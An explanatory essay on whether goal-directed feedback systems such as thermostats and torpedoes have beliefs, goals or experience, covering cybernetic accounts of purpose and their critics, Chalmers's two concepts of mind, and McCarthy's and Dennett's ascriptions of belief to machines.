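# Whether goal-directed feedback systems have mental states

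## Feedback systems, goals and the two senses of mental state

A goal-directed feedback system measures some condition, compares the measurement with a value set by its design or evolution, and acts to reduce the difference. A thermostat does this with the temperature of a room, a homing torpedo with the bearing of a ship, and the human body with its own blood pressure. People tend to describe such systems in mental terms, saying that the thermostat senses the cold and wants the room warmer, or that the torpedo is looking for its target. Philosophers of mind disagree about how literally to take this. Some think that a system organised this way really has beliefs and goals, however simple, while others regard the words as a convenient way of speaking. They also disagree about whether such a system could feel anything.

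The debate goes back at least to 1943, when three pioneers of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines) defined purpose in terms of feedback. The debate revived when the computer scientist John McCarthy argued that we may ascribe beliefs even to a thermostat. Much of the disagreement since then comes from people using the same mental terms to mean different things, so it helps to start with a system simple enough to describe in full.

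### A heater and a room

A feedback loop has a sensor, which measures the present state, and a set point, the value the system works to reach or hold. Subtracting the measurement from the set point gives the error signal. An actuator, such as a heater or a muscle, then acts with a strength or direction that depends on that signal. When the action reduces the error, engineers call this negative feedback. Auletta, Ellis and Jaeger (2007), in *Top-Down Causation by Information Control*, find the same parts in living things. In their account of how a body regulates its blood pressure or temperature, a comparator compares the body's state with the goal and sends an error signal, which activates a controller to correct the difference.

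Suppose that a heater warms a room. Write y for the temperature of the room, T for the temperature outside and r for the set point. The heater's output u is proportional to the error:

u = K(r − y)

The room loses heat to the outside and gains it from the heater:

dy/dt = −a(y − T) + bu

Here a measures how leaky the room is, b how much a unit of heating warms it, and K how strongly the heater responds to a given error. Take a = 0.1, b = 1 and K = 0.9, with a set point of 20 degrees and an outside temperature of 5. The temperature stops changing when losses equal gains, which happens when a(y − T) = bK(r − y). Solving for y gives

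y = (aT + bKr) / (a + bK) = (0.5 + 18) / 1 = 18.5

The room therefore settles at 18.5 degrees, and the heater runs steadily at 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35.

If the outside temperature then falls ten degrees to −5, the room cools, the error grows, and the heater's output grows with it until the room settles again at 17.5 degrees, with an output of 2.25. With a heater that has no sensor and keeps running at 1.35, the room would settle where 0.1(y + 5) = 1.35, which is 8.5 degrees. Feedback therefore reduces the fall in room temperature from ten degrees to one.

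The room never reaches 20 because this kind of heater produces heat only while there is an error, so some error has to remain to keep it running. The size of that error depends on the loop gain, bK/a. Here the gain is 9, so the remaining error is a tenth of the 15-degree gap between the set point and the outside temperature, or 1.5 degrees. The online notes Dynamics and Control, in *First-order system with proportional control*, derive the general formula, 1/(gain + 1), and point out that the remaining error does not depend on how quickly the system responds. Engineers who want to eliminate the error add a term that accumulates it over time, so that the output keeps rising until the error is zero.

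Household thermostats are cruder than this. According to a teaching page from the University of Exeter, almost all use on-off control, which runs the heater at full power below the set point and turns it off above it, with a small gap between the two switching temperatures so that noise does not flick the heater on and off. The temperature then cycles around the set point instead of settling below it. The difference matters little to the philosophy, and the proportional heater has the advantage that we can see exactly what each part contributes.

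The set point r is a goal in a fairly thin sense, but it helps explain the room's temperature. With the outside at 5 degrees, turning the dial from 20 to 22 takes the room from 18.5 to 20.3, and an account that left out the dial would not explain this rise. Auletta and colleagues stress that people built the thermostat's goal into it, and they conclude that the device is not an example of information control arising by purely mechanical means. In simple organisms, they write, genes fix the goals. Philosophers dispute whether that difference of origin makes the organism's goal any more its own.

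### Aboutness and experience

Neither equation refers to a mind. Whether the heater still has mental states depends on what makes a state mental, and two answers to that question dominate the debate.

One candidate is intentionality, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* defines, in essence, as aboutness. A state has intentionality if it represents some object or some way the world might be. A belief that the room is cold is an intentional state, and so is a desire that it be warm. The term is only distantly related to intending to do something; an intention is one kind of intentional state. Franz Brentano, who brought the idea into modern philosophy in 1874, held that all mental states have intentionality and that nothing else does. If he was right, and if the sensor's reading really is about the temperature, then the heater has a mental state. Anyone who finds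 this absurd has to reject one of the two premises. The usual response compares the reading to sentences and pictures, which are about things because people use them to convey what they think. Perhaps the reading is about the temperature only in this way, which philosophers call derived intentionality.

Brentano also noticed that the object of a thought need not exist. A person can want something that never comes about. The heated room is faintly similar, since the loop holds it steady by reference to 20 degrees, a temperature at which it never settles. The parties disagree about questions such as whether this is a primitive sort of directedness or merely a number on a dial.

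The other candidate is experience. Nagel (1974), in *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?*, gave the standard formulation: a creature has conscious experience exactly when there is "something it is like" to be it. He meant how things are for the creature itself, not what it resembles. Philosophers now call this phenomenal consciousness. Nagel took it for granted that bats have it, and he chose bats over wasps or flounders because people are less confident that animals further from mammals have any experience at all. This doubt extends to many of the animals that people most readily compare to feedback devices, such as foraging insects.

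Nagel also distinguished experience from intentionality. He argued that no analysis in terms of functional or intentional states captures what experience is, because such states could be ascribed to robots that behaved like people but experienced nothing. Later philosophers often used the example of a "zombie", an imagined duplicate of a person that lacks experience. On Nagel's view, a machine might qualify as having beliefs without there being anything it is like to be that machine.

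### One vocabulary for two concepts

Chalmers (1996), in *The Conscious Mind*, made this separation a general claim about mental language by distinguishing two concepts of mind. On the phenomenal concept, a mental state is a consciously experienced state, defined by how it feels. On the psychological concept, a mental state is one that plays the right role in causing or explaining behaviour, whether or not it feels like anything. Chalmers acknowledges that this narrow use of "psychological" is his own stipulation. He thinks both concepts pick out something real and do not compete.

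Many everyday mental terms have both a phenomenal and a psychological sense. Chalmers's clearest example is "pain", which can name an unpleasant feeling or the sort of state that bodily damage tends to produce and that leads to avoidance. People speak of a pain that lasted all day even though they did not feel it the whole time, which suits the psychological concept better. Yet they would hesitate to say that a system with the right causes and effects but no feeling was truly in pain. Chalmers sees little point in deciding which sense is correct, and recommends specifying "phenomenal pain" or "psychological pain".

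"Sense" also has two meanings. A system can sense its surroundings in that they affect it and the resulting states guide its behaviour, while a person who senses the warmth of a fire usually also feels it. Chalmers suggests reserving "perception" for the process and "sensation" for the feeling. "Want" is similarly ambiguous. He reads Sigmund Freud, who argued for unconscious desires, as implicitly treating a desire as the sort of state that brings about behaviour connected with its object. Conscious desire adds what Chalmers calls a "tug". "Aware" is ambiguous too. Chalmers uses "awareness" for having access to information and being able to use it to control behaviour, which he says can occur without experience. Taken loosely, this definition fits the heater, which has access to the temperature and uses it to set its output, but it doesn't follow that the heater feels cold.

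Chalmers proposes testing which of the two senses a mental term leans towards by asking whether something could be an instance of it without any particular feeling. Learning clearly could occur without one, since for a system to learn is, roughly, for it to adapt its capacities to new circumstances. Belief is harder to classify. Chalmers thinks he could have believed that Don Bradman is the greatest cricketer of all time while having quite different experiences, but he also finds some plausibility in the thought that a being with no inner life would only be a "pseudobeliever". He therefore allows two concepts of belief, a deflationary one on which it is purely psychological and an inflationary one on which it requires consciousness.

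People don't usually separate the psychological and phenomenal senses of mental-state words because in humans the two nearly always occur together. An injury, a flinch and a feeling come at once, and the word "pain" covers all three. This is harmless until someone applies such a word to a thing that has the causes and effects but, as far as anyone can tell, no feeling. "The thermostat wants the room warmer" may be true in the psychological sense, or close enough to be useful, but it will sound ridiculous to a listener who takes "wants" in the phenomenal sense.

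### Three questions

With the two senses apart, the question whether a feedback system has a mind divides into the following.

1. Does the system have information and goals? For the heater this is largely a question about the loop: whether the reading carries information about the room, and whether the set point deserves the name of a goal.
2. Are these states of information and these goals mental states, such as beliefs and desires?
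3. Does the system have experience?

Answering yes to one of these questions does not commit us to answering yes to the next. For example, Auletta and colleagues hold that a bacterium can use a temperature gradient as a sign of an energy source, and that living things recognise signs in this way without consciousness. They attribute information and goals to the bacterium, deny that it has experience, and leave open whether it believes anything.

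Whether a system's goal counts as a mental state depends on what "mental" requires. René Descartes held that the mind is aware of everything in it, and by that standard an unconscious goal could not be a mental state. Few people would accept that standard after Freud, and there is no agreement on any other single test. Pernu (2017), in *The Five Marks of the Mental*, lists intentionality, consciousness, free will, teleology (being directed at ends) and normativity (being subject to standards of right and wrong) as features that people associate with minds, but he declines to treat them as a definition. A thermostat arguably has a little teleology, but nobody credits it with free will. If Pernu is right that these features raise separate problems, the question "is it mental?" may have no answer until someone specifies which feature they mean.

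### What "must" could mean

People often make the stronger claim that a system which senses, compares and corrects must have beliefs and goals, or must have experience. "Must" can express at least three different claims here, and an argument for one may not support the others.

Saying that a system has mental states can mean that observers need mental terms to predict its behaviour. This is a claim about the usefulness of those terms. The heater is a poor example because two short equations predict its behaviour precisely. A foraging animal is a better one because no one has such equations for it. But even if someone proved that observers needed the word "wants" to predict the animal's behaviour, some people would still ask whether it wants anything.

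It can also mean that the functional description, the account of what the system's states do, logically entails mental states, so that anyone who accepted the description but denied the mental states would be contradicting themselves. This is plausible for some mental concepts. Chalmers thinks that asking how a system could learn is more or less the same as asking how it could adapt its behaviour to its environment, so someone who accepts that a system adapts in this way can't deny that it learns. But he and Nagel both deny that a functional description entails experience.

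It can also mean that such systems in fact always have mental states, even if it is logically possible for them to lack them. Nagel distinguishes this sense in a footnote. He concedes that perhaps there could not actually be a robot that behaved like a person and felt nothing, because anything complex enough to behave that way might have experiences. But if so, he says, nobody could discover it just by analysing the concept of experience. Chalmers goes further and accepts a factual claim of this kind. He denies that functional organisation logically entails experience, but argues that any system with the right functional organisation will in fact have the same sort of conscious experience, whatever it is made of. The two positions are consistent. However, his principle compares a conscious system with its functional duplicate, so it does not by itself settle whether a thermostat has any experience.

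The three claims need different kinds of support. Successful predictions bear on the claim about usefulness, and thought experiments about what is conceivable bear on the claim about entailment. Neither helps much with the factual claim, which needs a theory of which systems have experience and evidence from the humans and animals in which researchers can look for experience.

### The main positions

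Under Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, a system counts as having beliefs and desires when an observer can reliably predict its behavior by treating it as a rational agent that has them. Functionalists, whose founders Chalmers says include David Lewis and David Armstrong, identify a mental state with whatever state plays a certain causal role. Nagel and Chalmers reply that it is logically possible for a state to play such a role without any accompanying experience. John Searle goes further and denies that a system without consciousness has real beliefs, holding that it has only "as-if" intentionality. Some theorists, by contrast, hold that even a simple feedback system has very slight experience. Others think the important boundary is between systems that only correct errors and systems that deliberate, representing several possible actions and comparing their outcomes before acting.

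## The cybernetic account of purpose and its critics

The claim that feedback can give a machine a purpose grew out of wartime engineering. The mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a device to calculate from an aircraft's track where the aircraft would be when a shell arrived. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the project did not succeed, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as action that narrows the gap between the present state and an intended one. Wiener and Bigelow then wrote *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943) with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth. The paper proposed a single classification of behaviour for animals and machines, with purposeful behaviour as one of its classes.

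### A classification of behaviour

Rosenblueth and colleagues consider only an object's output, meaning any change it produces in its surroundings, and how that output depends on its input, meaning any outside event that modifies the object. They call this approach behaviouristic and contrast it with a "functional" study of how the object is organised inside. (Functionalists about the mind use "functional" differently, to refer to what a state does.) They define behaviour as any externally detectable change in a thing relative to its surroundings. Almost everything behaves in this sense, so they narrow the field with four divisions. Each one divides only the class named first in the row above it.

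| Division | Test | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Active or passive | Does the object itself supply the energy of its output? | A thrown stone is passive |
| Purposeful or random | Can we interpret the behaviour as directed to a goal? | A target-seeking torpedo is purposeful; a roulette wheel is built not to be |
| Feedback or non-feedback | Do signals from the goal modify the behaviour while it is under way? | A machine that steers towards a moving light uses feedback; a striking snake does not |
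| Predictive or non-predictive | Does the object act on where its goal is going to be? | A cat runs to where the mouse will be; an amoeba just follows whatever it reacts to |

Rosenblueth and colleagues define a goal as a final condition in which an object reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with another object or event. They reserve the word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour controlled by negative feedback. They thought teleology had fallen into disrepute mainly because people took it to mean that a later event causes an earlier one. Feedback doesn't require this, since a homing torpedo's rudder is moved by the present difference between the torpedo's heading and the direction of its target.

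The snake striking at a frog is a slightly awkward case for Rosenblueth and colleagues. They hold that all purposeful behaviour needs signals from the goal at some time, and the snake does see the frog before it strikes. But they argue that the strike is so fast that nerve impulses would probably not have time to travel from the eye to the brain and on to the muscles. This argument relies on the snake's internal workings, which their method was supposed to ignore. They could have relied on behaviour alone by moving the frog in mid-strike and watching whether the snake corrected its aim. Detecting feedback would still take an experiment, because a successful strike looks much the same with or without it.

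They also deny that all machines are purposeful. A clock is designed for a purpose and runs in an orderly way, but its movement doesn't tend toward a final condition. Someone may use a gun to hit a target, but the gun works just as well when fired at random. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism, by contrast, is intrinsically purposeful. If the ship turns after the launch, the torpedo turns too, whereas a bullet would not change course. Rózsahegyi (1969), in *A kibernetikai „belső cél" fogalom filozófiai tartalmáról*, an essay on the cybernetic idea of an inner goal, argues that nobody has to study the target to explain how the gun behaves, but the target's appearance changes the whole operation of the torpedo.

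The most striking evidence in the 1943 essay is a comparison between faulty feedback in a machine and a disorder of movement in people. Suppose a machine steers towards a moving light and badly overshoots when the light changes direction. The error is now larger and on the other side, so the machine turns back harder and overshoots again, in growing swings, until it misses the light altogether. Rosenblueth and colleagues compare this with patients who have damage to the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain. Such a patient shows no obvious disorder at rest. But when the patient tries to carry a glass of water to the mouth, the hand swings more and more widely as the glass approaches, and the water spills. Rosenblueth and colleagues suggest that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback mechanisms in purposeful movement. The comparison is good evidence that people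 guide their hands by feedback. It has no bearing on how the patient came to want the water, and a patient who spills it still had the purpose of drinking.

### Purpose and awareness

None of these definitions mentions experience, so we could apply all four tests to a thing without asking whether it feels anything. Yet when Rosenblueth and colleagues defend the concept of purpose against the charge of vagueness, they write that its basis is "the awareness of 'voluntary activity.'" A person who decides to drink chooses to bring the glass to the mouth, but not which muscles to contract or in what order, and the movements follow automatically. Rosenblueth and colleagues regard this as a physiological fact. They think it explains why physiologists had failed to reproduce voluntary action by stimulating the motor cortex, since the stimulation sets off the brain's output pathways but not a purpose.

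This is not a contradiction, since people presumably got their concept of heat from feeling warm, and physicists still define temperature without mentioning the feeling. But the parallel holds only if what people are aware of when they act on purpose is a feedback process, and the essay does not show that it is. The drinker is aware of having chosen to drink, but the feedback that steadies the glass comes afterwards, and most people know nothing about it.

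The appeal to awareness also helps only with people, who, unlike torpedoes, can often tell us which of several possible goals they have. For machines, Rosenblueth and colleagues can rely only on the phrase "may be interpreted", and they admit that their definition is vague enough to be "operationally largely meaningless". They keep the concept of purpose because they find it useful.

### Taylor's objections and the car that follows a man

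The philosopher Richard Taylor objected to nearly every term in this account. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), he points out that a motionless object counts as "behaving" if things around it move. He adds that Rosenblueth and colleagues never define "correlation", which ordinarily covers any mutual relation between two things. If any such relation will do as a goal, goals are very common. In Rózsahegyi's example, a wall clock that stops at eleven has reached a final condition without trying to.

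Taylor also raised the case of a pendulum, which Tugby, in *Teleology*, treats as one of the standard counterexamples. After a gust of wind disturbs the pendulum, it swings until it hangs at its lowest point again. But the pendulum counts as passive under the classification, because the energy of its swing comes from the gust. A more troublesome objection was that nobody can identify a machine's goal without tacitly bringing in human purposes. On this view, we know that the ship is the torpedo's goal because we know what torpedoes are for.

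In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener (1950) replied with the example of a car that follows a man along a road, clearly in order to run him down. They asked what important difference it would make to the analysis of the car's behaviour if mechanical sense organs and controls steered it instead of a human driver, implying that it would make none. In both cases the car turns when the man turns, and we need to mention the man to explain its path. *The Engineering of Purpose*, a chapter of Gary Cziko's book *The Things We Do*, opens with the passage.

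Rosenblueth and Wiener also denied that a machine's designer determines its goal. Tugby cites their example of a weapon that persistently kills people its designer never meant to harm because of the way it is organised. To identify such a machine's goal, an observer can put it in new situations and see whether it adjusts its behaviour to reach the supposed goal. This test is sensible, but it doesn't apply only to machines like torpedoes. Tugby notes that Rosenblueth and Wiener seem content to count a magnetic compass as goal-directed. Yet by the 1943 standard, only active behaviour could be purposeful, and the compass needle looks passive because it has no power source of its own.

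Taylor published a rejoinder in the same year. He granted that Rosenblueth and Wiener had cleared up some of his difficulties, and he accepted their complaint that he had offered no account of purpose himself. He now proposed that a thing acts purposefully if it wants something and acts in a way it believes will bring that about. He did not require the desire or the belief to be conscious. He suggested that a man whose chair collapses under him had believed it would hold, even if he had never thought about the chair. Rosenblueth and Wiener wanted to identify purposes without mentioning mental states, whereas on Taylor's account the torpedo has a purpose only if it has beliefs and desires. Because he allows these to be unconscious, he needs some reason beyond the torpedo's lack of consciousness to deny that it has them.

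Taylor also remarked that people do not have to watch their own behaviour to discover their purpose. This seems to me the best reply to the car example. Before the car has moved, the driver knows that he means to run the man down, and he would have had the same purpose if the engine had failed to start. The example shows that one analysis can cover the behaviour of both cars. Whether it also covers their purposes depends on whether purpose is a feature of behaviour, which Taylor disputed. Still, the mechanical car is not like a runaway lorry, and the man on the road would be wise to act as if it were pursuing him.

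### Missing goals and multiple goals

In 1959 the philosopher Israel Scheffler argued that the cybernetic account cannot handle cases in which a purpose produces no behaviour, or in which the behaviour never achieves the purpose. A driver whose engine fails is an example of the first, and a patient with cerebellar damage is an example of the second. Scheffler later developed the criticism in a book.

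One difficulty is that the goal may not exist. On the 1943 account, signals from the goal guide the behaviour. A final condition cannot send signals to the behaviour that leads up to it, because it has not happened yet. According to Rózsahegyi, Scheffler concluded that the goal must be an existing object, the ship rather than the collision with it. This fits the examples in Rosenblueth and Wiener's reply to Taylor, where they name the source of the sound as the goal of a sound-seeking torpedo. But on this reading, a search for something that does not exist has no goal. Tugby gives the example of scientists who try to discover a chemical element that does not exist. They are plainly trying to do something, but no signals from the element can be guiding them.

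Rózsahegyi adds that the object alone could not be the goal. Rosenblueth and Wiener accept that one machine may seek light and another avoid it. Both respond to the same lamp, so their goals must differ in the relation to the lamp that each tends to bring about. This makes the goal a final condition again, and final conditions lie in the future.

Scheffler's other difficulty is that the same behaviour can fit several goals. A cat crouches in front of a mousehole, and nothing comes out. We would say it is waiting for a mouse, but its crouching is equally consistent with waiting for a bird. Asking what the cat would do in other circumstances, much as Rosenblueth and Wiener proposed to test machines, does not settle which goal it has. The cat would pounce if a mouse appeared, but Scheffler pointed out that it would also go for a bowl of cream, even though it was not crouching there to get cream.

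Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, shows how hard it is to improve on this repair. Suppose the owner would offer the cat some salmon the moment a mouse appeared, and the cat would lose interest in the mouse. It would then fail the test for wanting a mouse, although it wanted one until the salmon came. We could add "provided that its goal does not change", but this uses the word we were trying to define. We could add "provided that nothing prevents it from catching the mouse", but nearly anything would catch the mouse unless something prevented it, so nearly anything would pass the test. Tugby does not claim to prove that no better formula exists, but he thinks the record of failures is a reason to treat goal-directedness as a real property of the system that explains such facts about what it would do.

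### The set point as the goal

Both difficulties come from looking for the goal outside the system, in an object or an end state. The obvious alternative is to identify the goal with the set point. Tugby credits Adams (1979) with a proposal of this kind, in which the position of a thermostat's dial represents the target temperature and the device uses that representation to guide its behavior, so it needs no signals from the target itself.

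This matters for the heated room, which settled at 18.5 degrees with the dial at 20. If the final condition were the goal, the goal would be 18.5, and the heater would have acquired a new goal when the weather turned colder and the room settled at 17.5. It makes more sense to say that the goal was 20 all along and that the heater fell further short of it. Also, if 18.5 were the goal, there would be no error at that temperature, and nothing in the loop would explain why the heater was still running.

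Treating the set point as the goal deals fairly well with missing goals. The set point is part of the device's present state, so no future state has to act on the present, and a thermostat can be set to 20 degrees even if the room never gets there. A torpedo can likewise be set to keep the loudest sound dead ahead even when there is no sound to steer by. But we then have to describe the torpedo's goal as a value of something it measures, and nothing in the set point refers to sinking a ship.

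For the same reason, the set point only partly solves the problem of multiple goals. It distinguishes a goal of 20 degrees from a goal of 18.5, which an observer could not do by watching the room in steady weather. However, the loop compares the set point with a sensor reading, so it does not settle whether the goal is to keep the room at 20 or the sensor at 20. Normally the sensor reads the temperature of the room, but a lamp placed beside it could make it read three degrees higher. With the other figures unchanged, the room would then settle at 15.8 degrees and the reading at 18.8. The reading would be slightly closer to 20 than it was without the lamp, and the room much further away. Most of us would say that the lamp had fooled the heater, but nothing in the loop rules out the interpretation that the heater's goal was a warm sensor and the lamp had helped.

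The cat is an even harder case, because nobody has found an internal setting that fixes its goal. Its brain may well have a state that specifies mice rather than cream. That would answer Scheffler's objection, but the state would have to represent mice, which takes much more than a setting for one measured quantity.

Tugby doubts that even the thermostat's dial represents anything to the thermostat. Representing a temperature that never comes about seems to be a case of intentionality, and he finds it implausible that such a simple device has intentionality, except as a metaphor. I think this objection refutes the claim that the dial's position means something to the device. It doesn't refute the weaker claim that the set point is a goal because of its role in the mechanism, where the loop subtracts the reading from the set point and acts on the result.

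The weaker claim needs a careful definition of "set point", or it will apply to the pendulum again. If a set point were just a value to which a system returns, the pendulum's lowest point would be one. So would the outdoor temperature, because an unheated room drifts back to it after any disturbance. The equation for this drift has the same form as the one for the heated room, with a different resting temperature and a slower return.

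To tell a goal-directed system such as the heater from a pendulum, we have to look at the mechanism. The philosopher of science Ernest Nagel (not Thomas Nagel) proposed that the relevant parts of a goal-directed system must be able to vary independently. His example, which Tugby describes, is the governor that James Watt fitted to the steam engine. As the engine speeds up, a pair of arms swings outwards and reduces the supply of steam. If we disconnect the governor, any engine speed is compatible with any position of the arms. Similarly, we can unplug the heater's sensor or turn its dial without changing the rest. The pendulum has no such connection to undo, because gravity and the position of the weight together fix the force that pulls it back. A system doesn't need a separate dial to meet Nagel's condition. In a flush toilet, as *The Engineering of Purpose* explains, we change the level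 at which the tank stops filling by moving the float along the link that joins it to the valve.

### What counts as feedback

Because the account depends on the feedback mechanism, it matters how feedback is defined. Wimsatt (1970), in *Some Problems with the Concept of ‘Feedback’*, complained that both sides had accepted the concept more or less on intuition, without examining it properly. He observed that Taylor and Scheffler had objected mainly to the behaviourist assumptions and the word "teleological".

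The complaint looks fair. Rosenblueth and colleagues distinguish a broad sense of "feedback", in which some of a machine's output energy returns as input, from the narrow one they adopt, in which the margin of error controls behaviour. Taylor thought the narrow sense was equivalent to saying that the effects of an object's behaviour act back on it to oppose whatever it is doing, but it is not. A swinging pendulum raises its own weight, and gravity then opposes the swing, which fits Taylor's version reasonably well although nothing in the pendulum measures an error. More than seventy years later, Tugby quotes the broad sense to explain what "feedback system" means in the 1943 essay.

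In *Purpose, Feedback, and Evolution*, Falk (1981) nonetheless defended the claim that negative feedback explains what purposiveness is, and tried to refute one of Taylor's arguments against it. He added a theory of natural signs and appealed to evolution to account for feedback systems that are adapted to their surroundings but have no designer. He held that evolution itself is neither purposeful nor a feedback system. He also explored why such an explanation of purpose leaves people dissatisfied, given that it can never eliminate luck.

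Evolutionary history could help with the lamp case. Animals that sense temperature presumably survived because this kept their bodies warm, and an animal that kept only its nerve endings warm would have gained nothing. This suggests that the goal concerns the body rather than the sensor. But the history is not part of the loop, and two identical loops could have different histories. Rosenblueth and Wiener wanted a machine's goal to depend on how the machine now works, so they did not let the designer's intentions decide it. Letting natural selection decide it means giving up that part of their view.

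### Goals without experience

The feedback account supports a modest conclusion about goals. If a system has a set point that can vary independently of the rest of the loop, we can judge the system's success against that set point and use it to help explain how the system responds to disturbances. Guns and pendulums have no such set point. Having one does not imply that a system desires anything, or that its goal concerns the world beyond its sensor.

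It also does not follow that success matters to the system. Hill and colleagues (2025) still find goal-directedness in biology philosophically problematic. They focus on survival goals, such as getting enough nutrition to the body's tissues, and identify normativity as a key feature of these goals. An animal that misses such a goal for long enough dies, but a cold room does not harm a thermostat. Hans Jonas, another critic of cybernetics, thought that machines lack goals of their own because they have no needs.

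The account does not address experience, as the car example shows by leaving out everything about the driver except the steering. The driver may be furious while the mechanical car feels nothing, but the analysis of the pursuit is the same for both, and it would be the same if the mechanical car were furious too.

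## Beliefs and goals ascribed because they predict behaviour

If purpose requires beliefs and desires, as Richard Taylor held, we need a way to tell whether a machine has them. One method is to ascribe some to it, predict that it will do whatever it believes will get it what it wants, and check the predictions against its behaviour. Interpretationists hold that a system which passes this test has beliefs and desires, however it works inside. The test doesn't check for experience, so a machine could pass it whether or not it has any.

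### McCarthy's belief predicate

McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, argued that ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine that it would express about a person, and useful when it helps us understand, predict or repair the machine. Legitimacy is easiest to judge for a machine whose workings we know completely, such as a thermostat, but ascribing beliefs is most useful when we know very little about how the machine works. McCarthy added that such ascriptions are perhaps never logically required, even for people, so he was not claiming that a functional description entails beliefs.

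He also wanted to ascribe mental qualities one at a time. A machine might have beliefs but no beliefs about its beliefs, and no capacity for love or humour. He therefore declined to answer objections of the form "unless it also does X, it has no mental qualities".

Someone with the complete listing of a computer program could in principle work out everything it will do without mentioning beliefs. McCarthy gave several reasons for mentioning them anyway. We usually can't observe the program's current state directly, and a simulation might run a billion times too slowly to be useful. Ascribing beliefs may also support general conclusions that no finite number of simulations would establish. It also helps with repairs. If a shared computer refuses to run one user's program, a programmer might guess that the system believes the user has just had a turn or has used up his quota. The programmer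 can often test such guesses while knowing surprisingly little about how the system works.

To make this more exact, McCarthy introduced a predicate, B(s, p), which is true when the machine in state s believes the sentence p. For a machine we understand, we can write out B by hand, matching states to sentences. We choose the language of these sentences for our convenience, and the machine need not contain the sentences.

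McCarthy doubted that anyone could write one such predicate to cover every machine in every setting. Instead he gave criteria for judging whether a proposed B is a good one for a given machine. Logicians call this a second-order definition, because it concerns a predicate and not the machine's states directly. A good B ascribes the beliefs we would expect the machine to have, which may be false. His criteria are roughly these:

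1. The beliefs include some of the more obvious consequences of other beliefs.
2. They change in reasonable ways, through inference, communication or observation, and not too fast.
3. They are as consistent as possible.
4. If some of them express goals, the machine does what it believes will achieve those goals.
5. If the machine makes assertions, it believes them, unless we have given it a goal that involves lying.
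6. Where appropriate, they include beliefs about itself, such as that it does not know how to do something.
7. There are no more of them than we need to account for its behaviour and its changes of state.

Because of the last criterion, we ascribe no beliefs to a stone that never changes or does anything.

More than one predicate may do well by these criteria. McCarthy's rule is that a machine believes p only if p counts as a belief under all the reasonably good predicates. He didn't expect these predicates to differ much, and compared finding one to solving a cryptogram. Solvers never prove that a solution is unique, but they almost never find two unless the cryptogram is very short.

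### The thermostat and the stuck valve

McCarthy's thermostat turns the heat on when the room is a degree below the setting, turns it off when the room is a degree above, and otherwise leaves it as it is. The simplest B ascribes three possible beliefs to the thermostat, that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and one goal, that the room should be OK. It ascribes no beliefs about anything else, even whether the heat is on, and no beliefs about the thermostat's own beliefs. The three beliefs come from observation and lead to actions that serve the goal, so they meet the criteria reasonably well.

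McCarthy said that nobody needs these beliefs to study thermostats, but he called ascribing them legitimate, partly to provoke people who thought such talk was just sloppy. He saw a modest benefit in it, since the same three beliefs fit thermostats that measure temperature in different ways. In *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines* (1983), a popular version of the paper, he conceded that thermostats alone would give nobody a reason to talk about belief, just as nobody would need a concept of number to deal only with zero and one.

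The thermostat probably does not meet his own standard of legitimacy. If we hear that a person believes the room is too cold, we expect her to say so when asked, check the windows, and put on a jumper if the heating has failed. If we hear the same of the thermostat, we learn only that it is signalling for heat, which is a small part of what the sentence conveys about a person.

It is also unclear what the thermostat believes. When a lamp stands beside the sensor, we could say that the thermostat falsely believes the room is warm. Similarly, the instructions for an electric blanket, which McCarthy quotes with approval, warn that a control placed on a radiator will "think" the entire room is hot. But we could also say that the thermostat truly believes the air at the sensor is warm. Its behaviour is too simple to decide between the two descriptions, and neither needs more beliefs than the other.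 If both are reasonably good, then by McCarthy's rule the thermostat believes neither that the room is warm nor that the air at the sensor is warm.

McCarthy's best evidence that ascribing beliefs is useful came from his home heating system, which had a thermostat on each floor and another for the hot-water tank. When the upstairs got too hot, he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that the rooms were too cold, or the tank thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was. Neither was mistaken. A controller was trying to shut off the hot water, but a valve had stuck. The mental terms organised the search quite well because they distinguished a false belief from a failed attempt. However, a plumber who suspected a bad sensor or valve would have checked the same parts.

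He also considered a thermostat with its wires to the furnace cut, and wanted to say that it still knows whether the room is too cold, because this would help the person repairing it. That is a sensible way to talk, but it is now supported by the thermostat's own state and what that state would do if someone reconnected the wires. The behaviour of the heating no longer supports it, since the furnace stays off whatever the thermostat registers.

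### Dennett's three stances

Dennett shared McCarthy's reasons for ascribing mental states to machines, but he was more interested in the general strategy of predicting behaviour this way than in criteria for particular beliefs. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) compares this strategy with two other ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, we use what the thing is made of and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume that it will work as designed. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, but the prediction would fail if someone filled the clock with liquid helium.

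When we take the intentional stance towards a system, we treat it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, given its purpose, and we predict that it will act accordingly. In chess this rarely identifies a single move, but it can cut a long list of legal moves to perhaps half a dozen reasonable ones.

Dennett claims that any system whose behaviour this strategy predicts well is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". He applies the strategy to thermostats, clams and even lightning, which an electrician told him always wants to find the best way to ground. He concedes that some of these ascriptions are only metaphors, but he sees no point in trying to separate systems that really have beliefs from those we merely find it useful to treat as if they did.

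Dennett requires the intentional stance to give us predictions that we did not already have, which excludes objects such as lecterns. We could credit a lectern with the belief that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and a desire to stay there, and correctly predict that it will not move. Dennett replies that we already knew it would not move and chose its beliefs and desires to fit.

The proportional heater, which holds the room at 18.5 degrees with the dial at 20, meets this standard rather badly. An agent that wanted 20 degrees and believed the room was at 18.5 would turn the heat up. The heater doesn't, although it can produce more heat and does so when the weather turns colder. We could add a desire to save fuel, but only because we already know where the temperature settles, which is how we chose the lectern's desires. McCarthy's on-off thermostat is a simpler machine but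 a better intentional system. This fits his remark that having beliefs is not mainly a matter of complexity. Cars are more complex than thermostats, but it is hard to think of any beliefs to ascribe to them.

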